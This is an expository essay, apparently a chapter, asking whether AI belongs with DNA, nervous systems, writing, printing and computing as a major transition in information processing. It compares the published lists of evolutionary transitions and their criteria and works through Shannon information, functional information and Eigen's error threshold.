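# Is AI a major transition in the history of information processing?

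## What is a transition in information processing, and why compare AI with one?

A transition in information processing is a change in how living things or societies store, copy or use information, large enough to alter what they can become. Biologists use the idea to explain how life grew more complex. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) proposed that complexity rose through a series of changes in how organisms store and transmit information. Historians apply a similar idea to writing and the printing press, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call AI the next case. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, the physicist Qi (2026) counts only three such changes in Earth's history: the origin of life, human language and the present AI revolution.

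Published lists differ in length and membership, but five milestones come up again and again:

- DNA replication, at least 4 billion years ago: cells kept their hereditary information in a stable molecule and passed a copy of it to their descendants.
- Nervous systems, about 600 million years ago: specialised cells carried signals quickly between particular parts of an animal's body.
- Writing, around 3200 BCE: people put language into marks that outlast the memory of whoever made them.
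- Printing with movable type, in Europe in the 1440s: a press turned out hundreds of near-identical copies of a text that scribes had copied one at a time.
- Electronic computing, from the 1940s: machines carried out long chains of logical operations without a person performing each step.

The two oldest dates are inferences. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* estimates that the organism from which all present life descends lived between 4.09 and 4.33 billion years ago and had a genome of at least 2.5 million bases (the chemical letters of DNA). According to *A new LUCApedia database for data-driven research on early evolutionary history*, that organism most likely already had a DNA genome, which would make DNA replication older by an unknown amount. For nervous systems, *Five Breakthroughs*, a model of brain evolution, reports a prevailing view that they appeared 600 million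 years ago, while *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* says only that they probably appeared before 539 million years ago. For computing, History of Information's *The Digital Age Begins* gives an alternative date of 2002, the first year in which the world's digital storage exceeded its analogue storage.

### Two meanings of "information"

The literature on these milestones uses one word for two different quantities. The older comes from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes. If a source produces symbols with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty per symbol is

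H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and the unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. DNA has four bases, so if all four are equally common each base carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The physicist Adami, in *Information Theory in Molecular Biology*, notes that most real DNA comes close to this figure, whatever the DNA does. Meaning plays no part in the calculation. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a passage that accompanied Shannon's theory, pointed out that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount.

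Functional information measures something else: how hard it is to hit on an arrangement that does a given job for its user. The biologist Jack Szostak and colleagues introduced it, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) sets it out in full. Take a system with *N* possible arrangements, and let *M* be the number that do the job at least as well as some chosen standard. Then

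I = −log₂ (*M*/*N*)

Functional information ranges from zero, when every arrangement works, to log₂ *N*, when only one of the *N* possible arrangements does. The chapter's example is a ten-letter message to a fire brigade. Of the 26¹⁰ possible strings, perhaps a thousand (FIREONMAIN is one) would bring a fire engine to roughly the right street. The formula gives about 37 bits of functional information for this message (the chapter's figure is 36), out of a maximum of about 47 for ten letters.

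A random DNA string and a working gene of equal length can have the same Shannon information but very different amounts of functional information. Suppose both are 240 bases long, and the gene encodes a protein of 80 amino acids that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. By Shannon's measure, each string holds up to 480 bits, and a computer needs the same space to store either. *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (Keefe and Szostak, 2001) describes an experiment that started with 6 × 10¹² random proteins of this length, selected those that bound ATP, and ended with four. If those four were the only ones that could bind ATP, the function occurs in one protein in 1.5 trillion, which corresponds to about 40 bits. The random string almost certainly encodes no such protein, so it scores zero for this function. The 40 bits is a rough estimate, because a selection experiment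 can lose working proteins, which makes the function look rarer than it is.

The score also depends on who or what is using the string. Adami's example is *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a parasite with a genome of almost a million bases. Within the soft tissue where it lives, about 89% of those bases carry information. Its bacterial ancestors had two to four times as much DNA, but the host's tissue supplies many of the chemicals that they had to make for themselves, so some genes stopped being informative and the lineage lost them. Wong and Prabhu (2023), in *Cells as the first data scientists*, argue that a DNA molecule would be only raw data in an alien biosphere whose chemistry had no use for it. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, define a source as information only when some receiver can react to its form in a functional way.

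The two measures are still mathematically related, and *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) derives one from the other. Someone who knows nothing about a sequence faces an uncertainty of log₂ *N*, which falls to log₂ *M* if they learn only that the sequence works and treat all working sequences as equally likely. The difference is Szostak's formula. Functional information is therefore the amount by which knowing that a sequence works reduces the Shannon uncertainty about it.

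Bits of storage are easy to count, but functional information is nearly impossible to calculate for anything complicated, because the calculation requires knowing how well every possible arrangement performs. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose a law of nature based on functional information, though they concede that nobody can currently compute it for most complex systems. Writers who compare milestones therefore tend to measure information in Shannon's sense but draw conclusions about functional information. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, calculated that the world's digital storage in 2014 held about 500 times as much information as the genomes of all living humans, counting a gigabyte of security footage the same as a gigabyte of genes.

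### Storing, copying and processing

A second confusion is between the different things that can happen to information. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) sorts technologies by whether they move information through time (storage), move it through space (communication) or transform it (computation). With a slight adjustment, the scheme also fits biology. Storing keeps information available. Copying makes another instance of it, whether in the next cell or at the far end of a cable. Processing turns it into new information or into action. All three need an information carrier, the physical thing that holds the information and that copies come from, such as a DNA molecule, a brain, a page or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

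| Milestone | Main information carrier | What it changed most |
|---|---|---|
| DNA replication | DNA | Copying |
| Nervous systems | Networks of neurons | Processing |
| Writing | Clay, papyrus, paper | Storing |
| Printing | Printed pages | Copying |
| Computing | Electronic and magnetic memory | Processing |

Some of these assignments are less clear than others. DNA also improved storage, since it took over from RNA, a more fragile molecule that probably served early life as both hereditary record and enzyme. Nervous systems are a clearer case. Cells signalled to one another chemically long before neurons existed, but neurons turned signals into coordinated behaviour faster and more selectively. Printing left the processing of texts to readers. Computing improved all three operations, but Hilbert and López found that processing grew fastest. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's general-purpose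 computing capacity grew by 61% a year, compared with 28% for telecommunication and 25% for storage.

Because the five milestones do not all increase the same quantity, anyone who adds AI to them has to say which operation it changes. Qi names two, processing and copying. The first claim is that, for the first time, the most complex information processing no longer happens only in human brains. The second concerns skills that people pass on by apprenticeship because no textbook captures them. Qi argues that language models absorb part of this know-how and make it reproducible at scale, and considers this more important than any single application. The two claims need separate evidence, because a machine could reason well while learning little of what a master craftsman knows, or reproduce existing skills at scale without adding a new kind of reasoning.

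### Transformative AI and the choice of reference class

To predict a new case from old ones, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases treated as relevant. That choice often determines the forecast before anyone examines the details. Someone who compared AI only to the internet, for example, would expect much less change than someone who compared it to the origin of species. In *How Big Is AI?*, Nielsen considers AI as another technology like the internet, as an economic revolution, as a different kind of species, and as a god. Nielsen uses the internet to explain early adoption, human history to think about the next thirty years, and biology for longer-range speculation, and treats the comparison to a god mainly as a warning that tools are not gods.

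The best-known standard for very large effects comes from the economic class. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be the main driver of such a transition itself, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

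The definition sets a high bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) acknowledged that AI was already changing business and surveillance, but judged that these effects fell far short of that bar. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like familiar talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

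Neither version mentions information carriers, copying or new forms of heredity. Karnofsky's definition is based on economic revolutions. An AI system could meet it just by doing most paid work cheaply, while a new way of handling information might spread for centuries before it had much effect on the economy. So showing that AI belongs with DNA and writing would not by itself show that it is transformative in this sense.

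Karnofsky also reasoned from past cases, but he used only two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both occurred within the past 10,000 years or so, the second within the past 300, and he concluded only that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such revolution as unprecedented or impossible. He based his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years mainly on discussions with AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical obstacles.

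### The argument in premises

Those who place AI on a list of informational milestones usually want more from history than Karnofsky did. Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. History contains a few steps of kind K.
2. Steps of kind K had very large effects.
3. AI is a step of kind K.
4. So people should expect very large effects from AI.

To claim that history contains a few transitions in information processing, we need a definition of "transition" that someone could apply without knowing how each one turned out. Existing definitions disagree. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, require that a transition change what can evolve afterwards, and they find five in the history of animal nervous systems alone. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) compares the major evolutionary transitions with a separate list of "codes of life", new systems for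 storing and passing on information, and notes that only two entries appear on both lists: the genetic code and human language. A definition that includes writing, printing and computing would have to be broader.

Premise 2, the claim that steps of kind K have very large effects, has to be an empirical finding. If K is defined partly by having enormous consequences, premise 2 is true by definition, and nobody can establish premise 3 without already knowing what the argument is meant to predict. Premise 2 also has to cover steps that met the definition but led to little, which lists drawn up in hindsight tend to leave out. Finally, it needs a timescale. Gillings and colleagues estimate that some 500 million years passed between the first nervous systems and the first brains capable of language, and an effect that slow supports no forecast about this century.

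To count as a major transition, AI has to qualify in its own right, not just as a late stage of computing. Gillings and colleagues treat digital information as a whole as the transition and AI as one of the ways it takes effect. On that reading, the transition began decades ago and AI is not a separate one. Qi places the transition later, arguing that earlier machines could only execute explicitly defined procedures. *Natural Intelligence* (2025), an estimate of how much information living things process, calls AI "the latest link" in a chain of computation that connects the whole universe. That view is hard to reconcile with a short list of sharp breaks.

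Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with some probability. It depends on AI sharing whatever features gave the earlier steps their effects, and a handful of cases over four billion years is little evidence of what those features were.

People use the conclusion that AI is a major transition to forecast the size and speed of change. Qi expects the organisation of education, research and production to change. Language let culture change far faster than genes could, and Qi suggests that humans working with AI may shorten the timescale again. According to Gillings and colleagues, a billion years passed between DNA and the first complex cells, and 4,500 years between writing and printing, while nearly all stored information moved into digital form in less than 30 years.

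Writers who agree about AI's place on the list disagree about the remaining forecast, which is about who ends up in control. Gillings and colleagues describe two outcomes: biological and digital codes compete through natural selection, or they fuse into a "superorganism" with a peaceful division of labour. In Macquarie University's *Man vs Wi-Fi*, Gillings warned that any symbiosis can turn parasitic, and said that whether the internet will cooperate with people is a cause for considerable concern. The futurist John Smart, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, also sees a symbiotic evolutionary transition under way, but welcomes it: "It is not a cage; it is a chrysalis." We cannot use premises 1 to 3 to decide between the two outcomes, because "very large effects" covers both. A forecast about control needs a further premise about when separate reproducing things come to depend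 on one another and which of them then gains.

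## Which events are on the lists, and are they one kind of event?

Most later lists copy, extend or attack the one that the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published in 1995, in a short paper and in a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. It has eight entries:

1. From replicating molecules to populations of molecules in compartments, the forerunners of cells.
2. From independent replicators to chromosomes, which link genes so that they replicate together.
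3. From RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA as gene and protein as enzyme, with a genetic code to translate one into the other.
4. From prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) to eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus, such as our own).
5. From asexual clones to sexual populations.
6. From protists (single-celled eukaryotes) to animals, plants and fungi.
7. From solitary individuals to colonies with castes that do not reproduce, such as ants.
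8. From primate societies to human societies with language.

DNA is the only one of the five usual milestones on this list, and its entry is as much about the division of labour between DNA and protein as about copying.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave two descriptions of what the entries have in common. Under the information criterion, a transition changes how organisms store and transmit information. Under the individuality criterion, units that could replicate on their own before the transition can replicate only as part of a larger whole after it. Human liver cells, for instance, descend from cells that lived and divided alone, but they now depend on the rest of the body.

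Even the main criterion is unclear. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* says the two biologists defined transitions primarily by information, but in their book they call the loss of independent replication the most important shared feature. They also admitted that the list was somewhat arbitrary.

### What Szathmáry changed in 2015

Twenty years later, Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut the list to seven. He made chromosomes a late stage in the origin of protocells. He made sex part of the origin of eukaryotic cells, because a mating pair does not become a component of something larger, as a cell does in a body, and its offspring are not mating pairs. He added one entry, the origin of plastids, the compartments where plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Plastids descend from free-living bacteria that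 a eukaryotic cell engulfed. The genetic code, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms, animal colonies and human societies with language stayed on the list.

He also introduced a class of "limited transitions", in which new higher-level units formed and lasted but did not give rise to a vast range of descendants. Examples include lichens, in which a fungus and an alga live as one body, and the supercolonies of some ants. The class matters for forecasting because a limited transition differs from a major one largely in how much follows it. A lichen, for instance, forms by much the same kind of union as a eukaryotic cell.

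Nervous systems are still missing from the revised list. Szathmáry mentions them among the open problems as a possible "filial transition", in which a new system of variation and selection arises inside an existing organism, as the vertebrate immune system did.

They are also missing from the other main lists in this tradition. In *What are the major transitions?*, the biologist Herron (2021) tabulated eight of these lists, published between 1974 and 2021. His table has eleven events, and none is the nervous system, writing, printing or computing. All eight lists include eukaryotes, multicellular organisms and colonies such as those of ants. Only three include language, and only two include the genetic code.

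Biologists who work outside this tradition choose differently. *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets the 1995 list beside Lane's ten great inventions of evolution, which include sight, warm blood and death, and Koonin's six transitions, which include viruses and protein folds. Only the origin of eukaryotes is on all three lists. *On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* adds photosynthesis, gene regulation, neurons and synaptic plasticity (changes in the strength of connections between neurons, which let a brain store memories) to the 1995 list.

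### Seven lists side by side

Writers who organise history around information also draw up different lists. Jablonka and Lamb build on the 1995 list and argue that nervous systems belong on it. Gillings and colleagues give a timeline from the first genes to digital storage, and Qi lists only the origin of life, language and AI.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, wanted a parallel to the biologists' list for human history. In The Technium's *Major Transitions in Technology*, he left out inventions such as iron, steam power and electricity because he was interested in how technology reorganises information. His six steps are language, writing and mathematical notation, printing, science, industrial production, and universal communication. The last is the spread of tiny chips that let ordinary manufactured objects compute and communicate a little, which he described as happening as he wrote.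 Industrial production is an odd choice for this list. Kelly argues that the scientific method, applied to craft, produced assembly lines and interchangeable parts, which he counts as ways of organising information. By that standard, it is hard to see why he excludes electricity, which also changed how factories organised their work.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil covers the whole history of the universe in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divides it into six epochs according to where information resides:

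1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in patterns of neural activity and connection.
4. Technology: in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. A universe whose matter and energy have become saturated with intelligence.

Kurzweil placed the last two of the six items on his list in the future. Those two are forecasts, so nobody can use them as evidence for a forecast.

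*Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (2021), by the biologists Robin, Denton and colleagues, sorts information into five levels. Level I is in the genome. Level II consists of epigenetic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. Level III is what animals learn and hold in their neurons, and level IV is what they leave in the world outside, from scent marks to books and electronic files. Level V is "dark information", which computer algorithms create and nobody can reproduce without the technology. The paper's example is facial recognition by machine learning, where people can check how accurate the output is but may not be able to understand the process that generated it.

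This scale distinguishes levels I to IV by where the information is, but level V by what produced it. The weights of a trained AI model are in electronic storage, so location alone would put them in level IV.

In the table, "part" means that an event falls inside a broader entry, and a dash means that it has no entry.

| Event | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry | Jablonka and Lamb | The Technium (Kelly) | Kurzweil | Robin and colleagues (levels) | Gillings and colleagues | Qi |
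|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes (I) | Yes | Part |
| Eukaryotic cells | Yes | Yes | – | Part | – | Yes | – |
| Nervous systems | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes (III) | Yes | – |
| Language | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Writing | – | – | Yes | – | Yes (IV) | Yes | – |
| Printing | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Computing | – | – | Part | Part | Part | Yes | – |
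| AI | – | – | – | Part | Part | Part | Yes |

DNA has its own entry on five of the seven lists, nervous systems on four, writing on three, printing on two and computing on one. Language, which is not one of these usual five milestones, also has its own entry on five lists. Only Gillings and colleagues include all five milestones, so the familiar sequence from DNA to computers is mostly a composite of lists made for different purposes.

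### Why the two criteria pick out different events

The information criterion concerns how a message passes from one generation or organism to the next, and the individuality criterion concerns what reproduces. Either can change without much change in the other. Someone who learns to write gains a new way to pass on information but can still have children as before. The ancestor of mitochondria (the compartments that supply eukaryotic cells with most of their energy) was a bacterium that joined a host cell. Both had their own DNA, and DNA remained the hereditary molecule, but the bacterium's descendants lost the ability to live alone.

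In a 2022 review, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Okasha names four changes that met only the information criterion: the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex, and human language. Whether sex belongs in this group is disputed, since it takes two individuals to produce offspring that one could once produce alone. Language is a clearer case because, as Herron remarks in Freethought Blogs' *Time for a revision?*, nobody supposes that words once replicated independently and then combined into paragraphs that replicate together.

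Biologists call an event that meets the individuality criterion a transition in individuality. The biologist Richard Michod has made the idea the centre of a separate research programme. In outline, free-living units form groups, and groups whose members work well together leave more descendant groups. The members may then specialise, and mechanisms evolve that stop any of them from multiplying at the expense of the rest. An older proposal by Okasha, which Szathmáry adopts, follows this process through the meaning of fitness, or reproductive success:

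- At first, a group's fitness is just the average fitness of its members.
- Later, the group has a fitness of its own, measured by the groups it produces, but this still rises and falls in proportion to the members' average.
- In the end the two come apart. An animal can leave more offspring because most of its cells have given up producing offspring of their own.

The last stage applies only to some cases. The biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which similar units such as the cells of one embryo stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike units join. Relatives can give up reproduction because their genes survive through the others. Partners in an egalitarian transition both have to keep reproducing, because neither can produce the other. A fungal cell in a lichen, for example, will never produce an alga. Conflict between the partners stays low only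 if each gets a fair share of the reproduction.

Some researchers now want to loosen the requirement that the parts were once independent. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) describes another route, in which a lineage produces the new components itself.

### The case for a single criterion

Herron compares the 1995 list to the list of planets before 2006, when astronomers adopted a formal definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, because any principled definition that kept Pluto would also have admitted many similar objects. Herron argues that biologists should likewise choose a definition, then include every event that meets it and no others. He defines a major transition as an evolutionary change that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning things that vary, inherit their variations and differ in reproductive success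 as a result. This definition removes the genetic code and language from the list and adds neglected cases, such as further unions between cells.

Okasha reaches nearly the same definition and gives three reasons for it. With this definition, biologists no longer need to decide what counts as a change in "the way in which genetic information is transmitted", a notion he finds murky. The remaining events are more likely to form a natural kind, a set of things that share real similarities. If they do, there is some hope of a general theory.

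Okasha's definition keeps only protocells, chromosomes, eukaryotes, multicellular organisms and colonies from the 1995 list. None of the five usual milestones is among them. Four were never on the list, and the fifth, DNA, is excluded because the definition omits the information criterion.

Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, uses the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds to explain why it matters whether the events form one. On this account, the members of a natural kind share properties that tend to occur together, either because some make the others more likely or because one mechanism maintains them all. The grouping must also be useful in explanations. Transitions in individuality seem to qualify, because cooperation, division of labour and selection acting on the group as a whole tend to occur together, and a biologist who finds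 one has reason to look for the others.

The resemblance does not come from common descent. Saberi cites the philosopher Brett Calcott, who compares it to the resemblance between the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately in response to the same physical constraint. Knowledge of past cases then applies to a new case that faces the same constraint.

Szathmáry rejects the demand for a single criterion and defends the theory's use of two. Anything that evolves by natural selection has to multiply and pass on variation, so he would be surprised if the great changes in evolution all concerned only one of these. Okasha reads him as also relying on the empirical claim that new kinds of individual usually need new ways of passing on information. For example, liver cells and neurons carry essentially the same DNA, so when a liver cell divides, something besides the DNA sequence has to keep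 its daughters liver cells. Epigenetic inheritance does this, and complex bodies could not have evolved without it. Ant colonies similarly depend on signals between their members.

Szathmáry also tries to show that every entry on his revised list meets both criteria. For the genetic code, he imagines two lineages of early cells whose codes only partly overlapped. If they came together in one cell, amino acids from both codes would spread into its proteins, including those that do the translating, and neither code could then replicate without the other. If this is right, the code began as a union of independent systems, but the evidence is mainly theoretical.

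Language is harder to fit. Szathmáry concedes that human groups are too short-lived to count as individuals as bodies or beehives do. He still answers yes "in another sense", and points to cooperation among non-relatives, food sharing, grandmothers as a caste that no longer reproduces, and language as a new system of inheritance. This stretches the criterion a long way, because although people in a society with language cooperate more, they can leave it and have children somewhere else.

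Szathmáry may be right that a new kind of individual usually needs a new way of passing on information. But writing was a new way of passing on information, and it arrived without a new kind of individual. A new information carrier therefore doesn't by itself show that a new individual is forming, and Szathmáry doesn't argue that it does.

### What a tidy definition leaves out

A single criterion makes the list more uniform but leaves out more events. In *Major problems in evolutionary transitions*, O'Malley and Powell (2015) agree that the 1995 list mixes different types of event, but they also object that it omits events such as the oxygenation of the Earth by photosynthesis and the acquisition of mitochondria and plastids. They propose to explain the great turning points through metabolism, the chemistry by which organisms obtain and use energy, but do not claim that this would make the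 events a unified set.

On his blog, Herron accepts much of this. He agrees that biologists had neglected plastids, which meet the individuality criterion. He thinks the complaint about mitochondria is overstated, since the 1995 book gives them a section and Michod's programme treats the union of two cells as the central event in the origin of eukaryotes. O'Malley and Powell also object that the list combines apparently unique events, such as the origin of eukaryotes, with repeatable ones. Multicellularity, for example, has evolved more than twenty times by Szathmáry's count. Herron replies on Freethought Blogs that nobody knows which events were truly unrepeatable, and that events can meet a common criterion without all being unrepeatable.

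Oxygenation transformed the atmosphere and may have caused a mass extinction, but it involved neither a new way of storing information nor a new kind of individual. No version of the framework that Herron knows of includes it. He points out that importance was never one of the criteria, although the name "major transitions" suggests otherwise.

Robin and colleagues deal with this by separating the type of event from the size of its effects. They keep both of the 1995 criteria, under the names "fusions" and "information leaps", and add the term "major system transition" for an apparently irreversible transformation of whole ecosystems. Fusions and information leaps often do not coincide with major system transitions. Eukaryotic cells appeared about 1.6 billion years ago or somewhat earlier, but remained minor members of bacteria-dominated ecosystems for roughly a billion years. They transformed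 those ecosystems only after complex multicellular bodies, sex and other innovations had evolved, with help from rising oxygen. On this view, eukaryotes were necessary for the change but could not have produced it alone.

### Two attempts to save the informational reading

Someone who cares mainly about information could replace the mixed list with a purer informational one, as Saberi proposes to do for cognition. Saberi splits the 1995 list into an individuality list, which has a uniform definition and allows detailed explanations, and an information list, which has neither advantage because "information" is too vague to cover all the entries and DNA and language evolved under different pressures. Cognitive transitions, however, could form a second natural kind, with its own definition and no members in common with the individuality transitions.

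Two existing accounts meet Saberi's standards. Barron and colleagues define a cognitive transition by a change in the computational architecture of nervous systems, and explain such changes by limited resources and the immediate benefits of using energy efficiently. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka define it by new kinds of learning and give more weight to how animals develop. Their lists of transitions roughly match. Saberi considers the accounts complementary because their definitions are at different levels of abstraction and their explanations cover different aspects of the same evolutionary process.

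This gives nervous systems a proper place but is less helpful for the other milestones. Both accounts concern how cognition evolved in animals, so neither was designed to cover DNA, printing or computers. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* instead proposes widening the original framework to cover biological units at every level of organisation, whether or not they are new evolutionary individuals. That would make room for cognition, but it would mean giving up the narrow definition that Herron and Okasha want.

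The second attempt, in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, looks for steps at which life crossed a "coding threshold". The biologist Carl Woese used this phrase for the point at which nucleic acids began to represent proteins symbolically. The paper sets three conditions:

- Symbolic encoding: symbols stand for functions, so that the information is partly separate from its immediate physical effects.
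- Interpretive machinery: something reads the symbols and turns them into working results.
- Recursive closure: the encoded information helps to specify or maintain the machinery that reads it.

The genetic code meets all three. Three-letter sequences of bases stand for amino acids, and a cell's translation machinery assembles proteins accordingly. That machinery includes proteins and RNA molecules that the cell's own genes encode.

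The paper states this loop as a fixed-point problem. Let *C* be the encoded descriptions and *I* the interpreter that reads them. The descriptions specify the interpreter, so *I* = *f*(*C*). The interpreter helps to build an organism that preserves and copies the descriptions, so *C* = *g*(*I*). A stable system is a pair (*C*\*, *I*\*) that regenerates itself:

*C*\* = *g*(*f*(*C*\*)) and *I*\* = *f*(*g*(*I*\*))

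A code does nothing without an interpreter, and an interpreter that depends on a code cannot exist before it, so the two have to develop together. The paper uses game theory to argue for the conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to this joint development.

Unlike a judgement of importance, these conditions can be applied without knowing what happened afterwards. They are also strict enough that the paper identifies only two such thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. It classes writing as a secondary development that amplifies and stabilises language. The conditions therefore clearly define a kind of informational event, with two members roughly four billion years apart.

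### What a mixed list does to a prediction

The argument about AI is that history contains a few steps of a certain kind, that these steps had very large effects, and that AI is another. If the list is mixed, the criterion for belonging to that kind can change partway through the argument. Eukaryotic cells and multicellular bodies are among the best evidence for large effects, and they qualify because formerly independent units merged. AI qualifies for a different reason, as a new way of copying or processing information. Anyone who makes the argument from such a list is using the effects of mergers to predict the effects of a different kind of event.

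Separating the lists removes the ambiguity but weakens the evidence in other ways. The individuality list has the best claim to be a natural kind, and Herron's version of it would include more cases. But it supports predictions about matters such as cooperation and conflict between the parts of a new whole, and it applies to AI only if some units are losing the ability to reproduce alone. Many of the extra cases, such as lichens, are also minor, so the typical member of the list would no longer have "very large effects".

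A list of informational events is closer to what people say about AI. The coding-threshold definition leaves only two precedents. A definition loose enough to include nervous systems, writing, printing and computing gives more, but these have less in common that could explain their effects, so a forecaster has less reason to expect the same effects from the next event.

Szathmáry thinks a transition is under way if independently reproducing units begin to join, benefit from one another's functions and show some novelty in inheritance. But he considers it impossible to predict whether the transition will turn out to be major or limited. Yet people put AI on the list hoping to learn how large its effects will be.

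## What did DNA replication and nervous systems change?

Biologists can explain fairly precisely, partly with a short formula, how better copying of genes made new kinds of organism possible. Nervous systems mainly changed what an animal can do with information during its own life, and the explanation of how they did this is less precise.

### Copying from a template

A DNA molecule consists of two chains of bases wound around each other. The four bases, adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C), bond in fixed pairs, A with T and G with C, so the order of bases on one chain determines the order on the other. A cell copies the molecule in three steps:

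1. An enzyme separates the two chains.
2. Another enzyme, a polymerase, moves along each chain and adds the matching base at every position. Opposite ATGC, for example, it builds TACG.
3. The cell now has two molecules, each with one old chain and one new one.

RNA viruses also copy their genomes by base pairing. *The not-so-infinite malleability of RNA viruses* explains that mutations arise when copying inserts a wrong base or when something alters a base afterwards. If nothing corrects the mistake, the next round of copying reproduces it as accurately as the rest of the genome.

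A polymerase will copy almost any sequence, useful or not. Jablonka and Lamb show why this matters with the chemoton, a hypothetical early cell devised by Tibor Gánti. It has a cycle of chemical reactions, a membrane and a chain molecule that it copies from a template. If the chain contains only one kind of unit, chemotons can inherit differences in its length, which affect how fast they grow, but little else. With two kinds of unit, they can also inherit the order of the units. A chain of 100 units has one possible form if the units are identical, 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) if there are two kinds, and about 10⁶⁰ if there are four, as in DNA. That is roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth.

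Szathmáry and Maynard Smith called these two situations limited and unlimited heredity. *A New Replicator* quotes a definition in which a limited replicator can exist and reproduce in only a few stable states, while an unlimited one can take a practically infinite number of forms. Szathmáry later added the test that heredity is limited if there are fewer possible types than living individuals. Cell membranes have limited heredity. A membrane forms only in association with an existing membrane of the same kind, so it passes on its type, but Jablonka and Lamb cite a count of just 18 such hereditary membranes.

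### How long a message selection can keep

Having 10⁶⁰ possible sequences is of little use if copying garbles them. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a genome can hold at a given error rate. A simple version of his argument follows.

Suppose one sequence, *L* bases long, works best, and that it makes *s* copies of itself for every copy that a rival makes. The polymerase gets each base wrong with probability *u*. The chance that a copy has no errors at all is then

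(1 − *u*)ᴸ ≈ e^(−*uL*)

For every copy a rival makes, the best sequence makes *s*·e^(−*uL*) perfect copies of itself. It keeps its place in the population only if this number is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives *uL* < ln *s*, or

*L* < ln(*s*)/*u*

The error threshold is the error rate at which the two sides are equal for a given length. With a tenfold advantage (*s* = 10), ln *s* is about 2.3, so the maximum length is about 23,000 bases at an error rate of one in 10,000 bases (*u* = 10⁻⁴) and about 2.3 billion at one in a billion (*u* = 10⁻⁹). At the first error rate, only one in 100 copies of a 46,000-base sequence would be perfect. Even with its tenfold advantage, the sequence would become about ten times rarer relative to its rivals in every round.

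Copying accuracy affects the maximum length much more than the advantage *s* does. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, while making copying ten times more accurate multiplies it by ten. In *Polynucleotide Evolution and Branching Processes*, Demetrius, Schuster and Sigmund compare the limit to the physical laws that stop trees growing taller than their wood and water supply allow.

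The change at the threshold is abrupt in this model. Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, describe it as a phase transition, like the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Below the threshold, a cloud of mutants surrounds the best sequence. Above it, the best sequence disappears and the population wanders at random among the possible sequences. A larger population does not help much, because the threshold exists even in an infinite one, according to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*.

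### Real genomes and the limit

*Mechanisms of viral mutation* (Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap, 2016) collects genome sizes and error rates for many viruses. The table uses its figures for five of them. Multiplying genome size by error rate gives the expected number of errors per genome, and the last column applies the formula with *s* = 10.

| Virus | Genome (bases) | Errors per base | Errors per genome | Limit if *s* = 10 |
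|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qβ, which infects bacteria (RNA) | 4,220 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 16,000 |
| Poliovirus (RNA) | 7,440 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 26,000 |
| Influenza A (RNA) | 13,600 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 92,000 |
| Mouse hepatitis virus, a coronavirus (RNA) | 31,400 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 660,000 |
| Herpes simplex (DNA) | 152,000 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.009 | 39 million |

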